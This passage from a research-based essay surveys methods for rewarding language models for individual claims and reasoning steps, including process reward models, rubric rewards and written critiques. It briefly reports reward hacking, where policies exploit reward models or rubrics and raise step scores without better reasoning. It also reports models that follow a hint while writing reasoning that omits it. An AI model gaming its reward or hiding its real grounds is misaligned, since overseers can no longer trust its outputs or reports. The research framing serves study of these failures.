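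Wu and colleagues also removed each reward model in turn. Without the factuality reward, the factuality score on the development questions fell from 0.825 to 0.640, below the starting model's 0.735, while relevance rose from 0.516 to 0.716. The policy answered directly, ignored the passages and made up facts, including the $2 billion figure for raising the ship. A policy that learns only to be relevant and complete may therefore become less truthful. But because this test removed the factuality reward entirely, it can't show whether the reward has to be attached to individual sentences or whether one verdict on the facts in the whole answer would also work.

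### Location and type of error

A mark records both where an error is and what kind it is. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues varied only where in the text the model received rewards. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue prompts without toxic language, using an existing detector that scores toxicity from 0 to 1. One version of the model received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity score of the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the text's toxicity score before the sentence was added minus its score afterward.

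If $P_j$ is the toxicity after sentence $j$, the sentence rewards add up to

$$(P_0-P_1)+(P_1-P_2)+\dots+(P_{n-1}-P_n)=P_0-P_n$$

The starting value $P_0$ does not depend on what the policy writes, so the two versions gave any given text the same total reward apart from a constant, and differed only in when they gave it. The average toxicity of the worst of four continuations fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards, which also kept the text more fluent.

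Marking where a fault occurs can thus help a policy learn even if it adds nothing to the overall verdict. This benefit does not depend on treating the policy as having claimed anything, because the fault may be an insult, which need not be a claim.

No experiment isolated the effect of marking the type of error. The question-answering experiment changed location, type and the use of absolute labels at once. It had no version that scored whole answers separately for factuality and relevance, so the gain from distinguishing false sentences from irrelevant ones remains unknown.

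### Marks turned back into comparisons

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) used marked answers to train a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. Annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in 277 answers and ticked reasons from a list. The model then rewrote the 1,303 disliked spans one at a time and was trained to prefer each version to the one before.

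Human judges gave the policy trained with marked passages a rating of 1634 on a chess-style scale, against 1465 for a policy trained on ordinary comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from 4 to 247 points, so the marks probably helped, but by how much is uncertain. Marking added little time, as annotators took 455 seconds to mark and compare a pair of answers and 419 seconds to compare a pair without marking it.

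Annotators agreed moderately about which answer was better but hardly at all about exact spans and reasons, the reverse of what Wu and colleagues had found. They had not been asked to find every fault, and the list of reasons for disliking a span included both "It states something that's factually wrong" and "I just disagree with it". Annotators who chose the second reason might have been expressing a matter of taste, or challenging the claim without giving their grounds.

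The two texts in each training pair ideally differ in only one passage, so that the comparison can isolate a single claim. But the annotator only marks the passage, and the model writes the replacement. If an annotator marks 23:10 as factually wrong and the model changes it to 23:40, which is also wrong, training favors one false time over another. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure each revision is an improvement.

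### Automatic checks of individual claims

Other recent work replaces the human marker with software. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims, searches the web for evidence and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports each one. If $F$ of the $T$ claims have support, the reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\cdot\mathbb{1}(\text{better than a reference answer})$$

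where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights for detail and relevance. If eight of ten claims have support, the first term is 8/11, or about 0.73. Dropping the two unsupported claims raises it to 8/9, or about 0.89. The program has judged every claim separately, but the policy receives one number for the whole answer. An answer with an unsupported train time earns the same first term as one with an unsupported remark about soup.

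In the main experiment, with $\lambda$ set to zero, the share of supported claims in Llama-3.1-8B's answers rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer also rose. With the first term alone, the share reached 69.7%, but a judge model preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. In an early run, when asked who Leon Wildes is, the policy described him as an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law, which did little to answer the question.

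Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a much coarser signal. A model compares the whole answer with web documents and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The table compares this reward with a VeriScore reward for Qwen3-8B, which reasons in writing before it answers. The last column shows results on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model assesses general quality.

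| | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| One verdict per answer | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The single verdict did better on all three measures. After this training, the average number of claims in the policy's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The policy had learned which claims to leave out, although the reward never identified a false one. Presumably, it tried many versions of each answer, and those without the false claims scored 1 more often. It also learned to say "I don't know", which contradicts nothing and so receives the full reward. On one set of questions, it declined to answer 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%.

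This is some evidence against the view that a model must be told which claim is wrong before it can learn to be careful. But it doesn't show that checking claims separately is useless. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues avoided the drop in general quality by also rewarding relevance, so the low AlpacaEval score isn't inevitable.

The two rewards also treat unsupported claims differently. VeriScore gives a claim no credit if the search finds no support for it, even if nothing contradicts it. The single verdict penalises only contradictions, so an answer can receive the full reward even if the retrieved documents mention none of its claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues tried a version of VeriScore that counted only contradictions, but the policy exploited it by making correct but less relevant statements. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses both the VeriScore reward and the single verdict as baselines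 for a newer method.

Some newer rewards try to account for how sure the model is. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has the model attach a stated confidence to every claim and rewards it with

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}(z_k-\epsilon)$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is correct and 0 if it isn't, and $\epsilon$ is a fixed cost for making a claim. A claim with probability $p$ of being correct adds $p-\epsilon$ on average. If $\epsilon$ were 0.3, the policy would gain by making any claim that was more than 30% likely to be true. Ana would not normally be entitled to state a train time on such weak grounds, though she might be if she said how unsure she was. An earlier stage of the training works on exactly this by adjusting the stated confidence to the model's actual accuracy.

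*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models without web searches. It rewards claims for truthfulness and coverage, judged against what the original model could already express correctly. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) labels the factuality of each sentence in a model's written reasoning by whether the evidence entails it.

### Critiques turned into span scores

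In *Text2Grad*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o reason about an answer, write a critique and then list the answer's good and poor spans. They trained a reward model to produce both the critique and the list. The policy received +1 for every token in a good span, −1 for every token in a poor one and 0 for the rest, but never received the critique as text.

The table compares this method with reinforcement learning from a single reward and with a version in which GPT-4o marked the spans without first writing an explanation. The summary score measures overlap with human-written summaries.

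| | Summaries | Programs that passed their tests | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 0.262 | 62.5% | 32.4 |
| Spans without prior explanation | 0.275 | 59.2% | 28.6 |
| Spans after a critique | 0.291 | 66.1% | 34.7 |

Marking spans without an explanation did worse than the single reward on programs and AlpacaEval, though better on summaries. When the researchers labelled more of the text, marking about 70% of the tokens individually, the summary score fell to 0.196. The explanation seems to have helped mainly by improving the choice of spans, since the policy received the same kind of number with or without it.

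Some objections cannot be tied to a span of text. In one of the paper's examples, the critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's worry that a manuscript may be rejected. The list of poor spans contains "first time author" and "finding a good editor", although the critique does not describe either phrase as false. An omission has no location in the text, so the conversion penalises words that are present instead. A person who read the critique would know what to add, but the training only makes the policy less likely to produce those two phrases.

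The reward model's marks were also unreliable on general questions. Only 46% of the tokens it marked as poor were in spans that GPT-4o had marked as poor, and it caught only 22% of the tokens in those spans. It did much better on programs, where the figures were 84% and 71%, perhaps because a bug is easier to locate than a weak passage. With human feedback, the summary score was 0.286, close to the 0.291 with GPT-4o's feedback, so the method does not depend on a machine critic.

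### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a particular prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a "pitfall", meaning a common mistake. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how rubrics have extended reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks whose answers a program can't simply check, and how they can penalise bad reasoning behind a correct mathematical answer.

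*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which a language model gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. The reward is the total weight of the good features present and the bad features avoided, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for the correct train time (22:50), 3 for citing the Sunday timetable and 2 for not telling the user to leave the restaurant too late. An answer that cites the Sunday timetable but misreads the time as 23:10, and offers no advice on when to leave, earns (0 + 3 + 2)/10 = 0.5. An answer that gives the correct time without a source and advises the user to leave too late earns (5 + 0 + 0)/10 = 0.5.

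The separate verdicts distinguish a false claim from an unsupported one and identify advice that conflicts with the stated time. The reward includes none of this information, so training would treat the two answers as equally good, although one speaker should withdraw the time and the other should give a source and change the advice.

Rubrics also differ from marks because someone usually writes the criteria before the policy answers. The criteria describe what a good answer should contain, so a false claim that nobody anticipated may go unpenalized, whereas a worker who marks a finished answer can object to any claim in it. Rubrics can at least make some checks more reliable. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses ordinary software for criteria with a definite target, such as a specific time, and a language model only for criteria that require interpretation.

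### A chance to retract

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy a turn to respond when a claim is flagged, whereas all the methods above end the episode once the policy receives its reward. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, flag claims that are probably false. The policy then sees the flagged claim in a separate prompt and has to maintain, retract or correct it. One further probe rewards good retractions, and another rewards corrections that identify the mistake and replace it with something true.

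This comes closer to holding a speaker responsible for a claim than a −1 at the end of a sentence does, because the flag identifies a particular claim and the policy can withdraw it. But the flag gives no reason, and neither reward probe grades a defence. A model that was right about the train would need a reward for saying so and showing the timetable. Otherwise, it might learn to give in whenever someone challenges it.

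With the probes, the trained version of Gemma-3-12B made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of these percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, and 13 came from the repairs themselves. The other 35 came from inserting the repairs while the model was still writing its answer, which made the text that followed more accurate. The greater accuracy might mean that the model stopped relying on claims it had withdrawn, or only that having its own retractions in context made it more cautious about everything.

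## Training experiments in which reasoning steps are scored

Much of the research on judging a model's claims one at a time concerns mathematics, where a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A judge can check whether each line of a solution is true and whether the earlier lines justify it. Checking only the final answer can miss false or unjustified lines, because a solution that contains them may still reach the correct answer.

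### A right answer from a wrong step

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) show how a model they trained at DeepMind answered a word problem. In the problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The model multiplied 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and answered 12.

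Outcome supervision passes the whole solution because its answer, 12, matches the answer key. Process supervision accepts the first multiplication but rejects the line about days, the only claim in the solution that a speaker would have to take back.

The team trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and measured both the share of problems with a wrong final answer and the share of right answers that contained at least one wrong step. People estimated the second share by reading 200 solutions with right answers from each model.

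The team trained some versions of the model to imitate the written solutions that come with the problems. Other versions started from five worked examples, generated many solutions and were trained on those that ended in the right answer. The team also trained two reward models to give a score after every step. One, the outcome reward model, predicted whether the solution would end in the right answer, and the other, the process reward model, predicted whether people would judge the steps so far to be correct. At test time, each version generated 96 solutions to a problem, and the team chose one by a vote or with a reward model.

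| How the model learned | How the team chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, keeping right answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating written solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Practice, keeping right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
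| Imitation, then practice with outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then practice with process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the first two rows, the models got nearly the same number of answers right, but the one that learned only from final answers more often reached them through bad reasoning. The step figures are noisy. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both readers had to find a mistake, and 31.7% if one reader was enough.

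The experiment is weak evidence that marking wrong steps reduces hidden mistakes. Among the models that imitated written solutions, replacing the outcome reward model with the process reward model changed the rate of hidden mistakes from 4.4% to 3.5% in one comparison and from 3.4% to 3.8% in the other. Both changes are well within the noise. Imitating the written solutions made a much larger difference. Uesato and colleagues count imitation as process-based because the model learns from every step, but imitation gives the model good solutions to copy and doesn't mark errors in the model's own work.

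The outcome reward model also assessed individual steps better than its training would suggest. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time, probably because recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer. For a model that had never been trained to imitate the written solutions, training with this reward model's scores instead of the answer key reduced the rate of hidden mistakes from 12.4% to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

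In the version trained with step scores, the system generated 96 candidates for each step, kept the one with the highest score and continued from there. The model then learned to imitate the finished solutions, so even this version received no feedback that a step was wrong.

### How people labelled 800,000 steps

OpenAI tried the same idea with harder problems and far more labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023). The researchers collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems and published the labels as a dataset called PRM800K.

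Labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contained only calculations that a reader could easily verify. A positive step met these conditions and also made progress towards the solution. Every other step was negative.

Positive and neutral steps are both correct but differ in usefulness. The negative label covers false steps, but also true steps whose calculations are too long to check easily. A writer who skips the working for a correct result can therefore get the same label as one who gets the result wrong, even though the first should only add detail and the second should retract the claim.

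Labellers were given the correct final answer but not a reference solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards a particular method. Most of the solutions they labelled had wrong answers but had been scored highly by the current reward model. Labellers stopped at the first step they marked as negative. This kept the comparison with outcome supervision simple, because both methods show that a bad solution contains a mistake, and process supervision adds only the location of the first one.

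Stopping there leaves the later steps unscored. If a model misreads the timetable in its second line and tells Ben when to leave the restaurant in its fifth, the labeller never reaches the advice. In earlier work by Uesato and colleagues, labellers also looked for the first major mistake, but the team then labelled every later step "incorrect", including any that didn't depend on it. Neither dataset records which later steps depend on the mistake.

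To score a whole solution, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that the reward model gave to its steps:

$$\text{score}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that step $i$ is positive or neutral. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of about 0.60, and twenty give about 0.36, so the method slightly favours short solutions. A single step at 0.1 keeps the whole score at or below 0.1. By contrast, when Wu and colleagues added up their rewards, a false sentence could still raise the total.

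The researchers had a model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and used a reward model to pick one solution per problem. The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. The two reward models were trained on quite different sets of solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller, better controlled experiment in which the large process reward model replaced the human labellers. It labelled the same solutions either step by step or as wholes, and the step labels produced better reward models at every amount of data. Since the same model supplied both kinds of label, the gain must come from locating the first mistake.

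Lightman and colleagues found a clearer benefit than Uesato and colleagues did, and they think this is mainly because they had many more labels. But their experiment tested how well a judge chooses among finished solutions. They deliberately did not use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment can't show whether such scores make a model reason better. They also graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so a chosen solution could still contain a sentence like the one about days in a day.

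Human step labels were expensive, so researchers replaced them, first with computer-generated labels and later with judgements by language models. Some developers stopped scoring steps altogether.

### Labels from finishing a solution many times

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) label steps without human judges. They cut a solution off after the step being labelled and have a language model, the "completer", finish it $N$ times. If $c$ of the completions reach the known right answer, the step's soft label is $c/N$. Its hard label is 1 if at least one completion reaches that answer and 0 otherwise.

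These labels measure what Wang, Li and colleagues call a step's potential to lead to the right answer. A step with high potential is often correct, but the problem about Tyrion's masks shows how a false step can also score highly. A completer continuing from "there are 2 days in a day" still has the original question and the figure of 6 masks a day in its input, so it may well write the correct answer, 12. If seven of eight completions do so, the false step gets a soft label of 0.875 and a hard label of 1.

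More generally, if each completion independently has a probability $p$ of reaching the right answer, the hard label is positive with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Suppose a completer reaches the right answer 20% of the time after a certain false step, but only 5% of the time after a true step in a much harder problem.

| Step | Success per completion | Labelled good, $N=4$ | Labelled good, $N=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
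| False, but easy to recover from | 20% | 59% | 83% |
| True, but in a hard problem | 5% | 19% | 34% |

The false step gets the better label in both columns. Extra completions don't solve the problem, because they make both the true step and the false one more likely to pass. When Wang, Li and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand, the hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions and less accurate with more. They attributed the decline to false steps that passed.

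The label also depends on how strong the completer is. *Athena* (2025) points out that a strong completer can reach the right answer despite a wrong step, and a weak one can fail after a right step. In its tests, labels from a weak completer were 78.2% accurate and those from a strong one were 83.4% accurate. Keeping only the labels on which the two agreed raised accuracy to 94.1%.

A faster version of the method can identify the wrong step as the first error. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) searches for the first error by repeatedly halving the solution. If any completion from the midpoint reaches the correct answer, the search treats the first half as correct and moves on to the second. If the only mistake in an eight-step solution is in step 3, but a completion starting after step 4 recovers from it, the search moves on to steps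 5 to 8, which contain no mistakes.

Still, the labels forecast success, so they are useful for training if the aim is more right answers. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a reward model on the labels and used it to reward the language model Mistral-7B at the end of each step. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when an outcome reward model gave one reward at the end of the solution. On harder problems, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% with the outcome reward model.

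### Choosing right answers and finding wrong steps

Alibaba's Qwen team encountered the difference between forecasting and judging while building its own reward models. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of model on step labels from several sources and tested each version in two ways. In one test, the reward model picked the best of eight solutions and was scored only on whether the final answer was correct. In the other, a benchmark called ProcessBench, it had to find the first wrong step or recognise that there was none.

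| Source of the step labels | Right answer among eight | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Completions | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgement | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Completions and a language model in agreement | 67.6% | 73.5 |

In the first three rows, the two tests rank the sources in opposite orders. The sources differ only slightly in choosing answers, and none of the three beat a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%. They differ widely in finding mistakes, although there were less than a third as many human labels as others. For the last row, the team kept a solution only if the completions and a language model agreed on where its first error was. This filter discarded about 60% of the data in an earlier trial.

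Like the solution about Tyrion, some ProcessBench solutions have a right answer but a wrong step. A reward model trained on the published Math-Shepherd labels found the wrong step in 3.8% of these cases, and one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%. The team's largest model, trained on the filtered labels, found it in 58.1%. These figures are averages across four sets of problems, one with only seven cases. Pooling all 521 cases gives the same ranking, with rates of roughly 4%, 33% and 66%.

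A label made from completions is unlikely to catch a mistake in a solution that still reached the right answer. Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting scores as closer to those of a "value model", which predicts future success, than to a judgement of the current step. They also found that several published process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step, where the answer usually appears, in more than 40% of solutions. Developers had tuned these models to pick right answers, and the models had largely ended up scoring answers instead of steps.

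### Training without step scores

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, decided not to score steps when it trained its reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an initial version, R1-Zero, that earned rewards only for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The team did not use a learned reward model to score outcomes or steps on reasoning tasks, because it had seen policies learn to exploit such models during long training and because retraining the reward models was costly. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also abandoned process reward models because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct.

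The mathematics shows what happens to a wrong step in this kind of training. The model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and solution $i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation cover the group. Suppose that 4 of 16 solutions are right and earn 1, the others earn 0, and all have the correct format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training applies that number to every token in the solution. If the solution about Tyrion were one of the four, the line about days would get +1.73 along with the rest.

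R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a math competition for strong school students, nevertheless rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, it also began to interrupt itself with "wait" and go back over earlier lines, although nobody had marked those lines as wrong. A model can learn to revise its own steps from feedback on final answers alone, at least when revision leads to more right answers. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, and DeepSeek had to add a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

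More recent papers also warn about exploitation. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that a policy trained directly on a process reward model's scores can learn to raise those scores without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises a similar concern and replaces the learned model that scores steps with a program that checks whether each step's input and output have the declared types. Such a check is harder to exploit, but it covers only what a programmer can specify, and a type check would accept 23:10 as a train time even if no train leaves then.

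Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) also give a theoretical argument, in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, that step labels are less necessary than they seem. They suppose that each step has a reward and that outcome supervision reveals only the total, and they prove that learning from totals is not much harder than learning from the individual rewards. For example, if a solution with steps A and B earns 1 in total, one with A and C earns 2, and one with B and C earns 1, then A and C must each be worth 1 and B must be worth 0, even though nobody scored the steps individually.

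With many solutions and noisier inference, the error in estimating how much reward a new policy would earn is at most on the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in a solution, $n$ the number of solutions, $|\mathcal R|$ the number of reward functions under consideration, and $\delta$ the accepted probability that the bound fails. $C$ measures how much more often the new policy takes any given step than the policy that produced the data. The result also extends to comparisons between whole solutions.

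The inference about A, B and C depends on the same steps appearing in different solutions. A language model's steps almost never recur after exactly the same text, so a reward model has to detect when two steps are relevantly alike. More importantly, the inference requires the total to be the sum of whatever the judge cares about in each step. A final-answer check gives the solution about Tyrion full marks, which is consistent with step rewards of 0 for everything except the answer. The theorem shows that step rewards can be inferred from totals, but those rewards won't reflect false steps that have no effect on the total.

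Jia and colleagues also ask which forecasts make good step rewards. Suppose that the chance of reaching the right answer is 0.5 at the start. In one solution, it is 0.9 after the first two steps, and the last step then gives a wrong answer. In another, it is 0.3 after the first two steps, and the last step gives the right answer. Rewarding each step with the chance of success after it favours the solution that fails, by $0.9+0.9+0=1.8$ to $0.3+0.3+1=1.6$. Rewarding each step with the change in that chance gives

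$$0.4+0-0.9=-0.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad -0.2+0+0.7=0.5$$

so the solution that succeeds comes out ahead. Jia and colleagues prove that rewards of this second kind, known as advantages, can serve as an optimal process reward, and that rewards of the first kind may not.

In this example, if the chance of answering 12 was 0.9 before the line about days in a day and 1 after it, the line earns +0.1. The changes in this example always add up to the final outcome minus the starting chance. The step rewards may therefore help the policy learn, but they add no information about truth beyond what the final answer already gave.

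### Verifiers that write out the fault

Another response to poor step scores is to make the judge explain them. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of training with language and ranks them by how much of the wording they keep. Process supervision ranks near the bottom because it turns each judgement into a number and drops the words. PRM800K had no words to drop, since its labellers only chose one of three labels. The survey notes that verifiers keep more of the judgement when they reason in writing before scoring a step.

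*PRO-Step* (2026) trains a verifier of this kind for models that search for documents while they reason. The verifier writes a rationale and then labels the step, checking whether its logic is valid and whether the retrieved passages support it. A step can fail either check alone, for example when its logic is valid but the passages don't support it. *BioPRM* (2026) does something similar for laboratory protocols, with a verdict on each step, a type of error and a separate verdict on the whole protocol.

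*DeepSeekMath-V2*, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, applies written criticism to mathematical proofs, which may have no final answer to check against an answer key. A verifier model reads a proof, describes its faults and scores it 1, 0.5 or 0. A verifier rewarded only for matching an expert's score could correctly give a bad proof 0 while describing a fault that isn't there. DeepSeek therefore trained another model to check whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score, and made its assessment part of the verifier's reward.

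This addresses the problem that McAleese and colleagues had with CriticGPT's invented bugs. It also tests the critic's claims of error, somewhat as the critic tests the proof. However, this testing happens through training, and the model that wrote the proof has no chance to reply.

That model's reward depends on the verifier's score, not directly on the list of faults. But the model also has to assess its own proof, and it gets a higher reward for admitting a fault than for presenting a flawed proof as complete. Unlike most training methods for reasoning, this one rewards the model not only for being right but also for accurately reporting what it has and hasn't established, which is close to rewarding it for claiming only what it is entitled to claim.

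### What a step score is about

Suppose a model works out how many masks Tyrion uses and writes "3 × 2 = 7" and then "7 × 2 = 14". The second line correctly doubles a wrong result. A judge of claims would accept the arithmetic but say the number of masks is wrong, while a judge of inferences would pass the line because doubling the 7 was the right next step. Uesato and colleagues' scheme labels the line "incorrect" because a mistake came earlier, and PRM800K does not label it.

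The line about days in a day has the opposite fault. Its conclusion, that Tyrion uses 12 masks in two days, is true, and the multiplication is correct, but its stated reason is false. One label for the whole step can't mark the reason as false and the rest as true. A person who chose "negative" probably had the false reason in mind, but the dataset doesn't record that.

The scoring instructions often cover claims and inferences together. *VersaPRM* (2025) counts a step as good only if it is correct, easy to verify, follows logically from the previous steps and takes the solution in a sensible direction. A good step may also correct an earlier mistake. These criteria are reasonable for a reader to apply, but a step that fails one of them may get the same bad label as a step that fails them all.

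Proofs that use assumptions show especially clearly that a judge sometimes has to look at the inference. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives a short proof that if A is true, then A is true whenever B is. The proof assumes A and then B, repeats A from the first line, and concludes that B implies A. It lists, for each derived line, the lines it rests on. Someone who writes such a proof is committed only to what follows from assuming A and B, not to A or B themselves, which may both be false. A judge who marked the line "B" as false would have mistaken an assumption for a claim.

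The same format would allow a separate mark for each inference. If the proof cited the wrong lines for its conclusion, a judge could reject the citation without rejecting the conclusion. None of the datasets described above labels inferences separately. So if a human step label attributes a commitment at all, it attributes a commitment to the claim and its support together.

A label made from completions attributes no commitment to either. It is like a bookmaker's odds on a student passing an exam. The odds may be accurate, and they may fall after a bad mistake in the first question, but the bookmaker hasn't marked the paper. The student couldn't contest the odds by showing that the working was sound, because the bookmaker never said it wasn't. A verifier that identifies a false line and explains why it is false does raise a specific objection to answer.

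### Whether the written steps are the model's grounds

All these methods assess a model's written reasoning, which may not be the reasoning that produced its answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that most of the computation happens inside the network and that the written steps need not represent it. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) similarly notes that researchers can't verify that a model's written reasoning was causally necessary for its answer. Research in 2025 and 2026 added support for this caution by finding that models given a hint often change their answer to match it and then present reasoning that doesn't mention the hint. The written steps probably contribute more to the answer on problems that a model can't solve without writing out intermediate results.

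This matters less for Brandom than one might expect, because a speaker can defend a claim with a good reason that played no part in reaching it, as Tom does when he points out that his apple is a red Winesap. Likewise, a model that offers a valid proof gives others grounds they can check and use, even if it found the result another way. If a judge shows that the proof fails, the model loses that support for its claim, whatever happened inside the network.

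This matters more for training. A score on a step is meant to change how the model reasons, but it applies only to what the model wrote, so the easiest change may be to the wording. The solution about Tyrion is a plausible example. The model was right to multiply by 2, but it is hard to see how it could have got that number from a belief about the number of days in a day. More likely, it got the 2 from the question and garbled the explanation. A low score for that line might teach the model to write "there are 2 days to count" instead. That would be a better reason to give Carla, but the multiplication would be the same as before.

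## Training experiments with written criticism

How much a policy learns from a written critique depends on how developers use it. They can have a model use the critique to revise the answer, then train the policy only on the revision. They can also keep the critique in the text the policy reads, train the policy to write the critique, or reduce the critique to numbers, as Text2Grad did.

Models trained with critiques usually end up more accurate than models trained on rewards alone. But a critique often includes a correction as well as an objection, and a model can improve by learning the right answer without being held responsible for its mistake.

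### Revising an answer and imitating the revision

Scheurer and colleagues developed imitation learning from language feedback in 2022 and 2023. In the version described in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), a language model writes an output, such as a summary of a document. A person writes feedback on it, and the model then writes a refinement meant to incorporate that feedback. Another model checks whether it does by answering a yes-or-no question. The researchers then fine-tune the model to imitate the refinements, and the cycle can repeat.

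Suppose a model says the last Sunday train leaves at 23:10, and a person writes, "That's the weekday timetable. On Sundays it's 22:50." The model writes a new answer with 22:50, the answer passes the check, and fine-tuning makes the model more likely to give 22:50 when asked the original question. The final training example leaves out the person's correction, so it would look the same if the model had been right the first time.

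The check also tests compliance with the feedback rather than accuracy. If the person had misread the timetable and "corrected" 22:50 to 23:10, a refinement that adopted the mistake would pass and one that kept 22:50 would fail. The method assumes that the feedback is informative and of high quality, which is reasonable for careful annotators, but it gives the model no way to defend a claim.

In Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, the feedback comes from a model instead of a person. In the first stage, a model answers a prompt, often one designed to elicit something harmful. It then criticises its answer against a written principle and revises it, and the developers fine-tune the model on the revisions. The second stage returns to comparisons between whole answers, with a model as the judge.

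The written principle improves on an unexplained label because it states the norm that the critic is applying. But a principle about harm is not mainly a standard for claims. Instructions for breaking into a car can be harmful even if every sentence in them is true, so a critique of them objects to the model's having answered and may not dispute any of its claims. Self-criticism can also miss factual errors. Tayal and colleagues report that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model it criticises. For example, a model that wrongly applies the weekday timetable to Sundays will not detect the error when it checks its own answer of 23:10.

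Later researchers have used imitation of revised answers as a baseline, and it improves reasoning only modestly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-GRPO*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and averaged its scores on eight reasoning tests. The average was 32.0 before training, 34.3 after the model imitated its own correct answers, and 35.2 after it imitated correct revisions written in response to critiques. Reinforcement learning with only a right-or-wrong reward reached 41.2. On this model, switching from imitation to reinforcement learning raised the average much more than adding critiques to imitation did.

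### Training the first attempt on the second

Most users want a good first answer without having to criticize the model's attempts themselves. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, therefore gave a model critiques during training and then measured how well it answered without them. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered a question, received a critique of up to 200 words from a much larger Qwen3 model (235 billion parameters), and tried again.

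Their first method is self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output under better conditions. Write $x$ for the question, $y_0$ for the first attempt, $c$ for the critique and $y_1$ for the second attempt. The policy wrote $y_1$ after reading $x$, $y_0$ and $c$, but training adjusts the probability of $y_1$ given $x$ alone. The direction and size of the adjustment depend on

$$A = R(x,y_1) - \overline{R}_0$$

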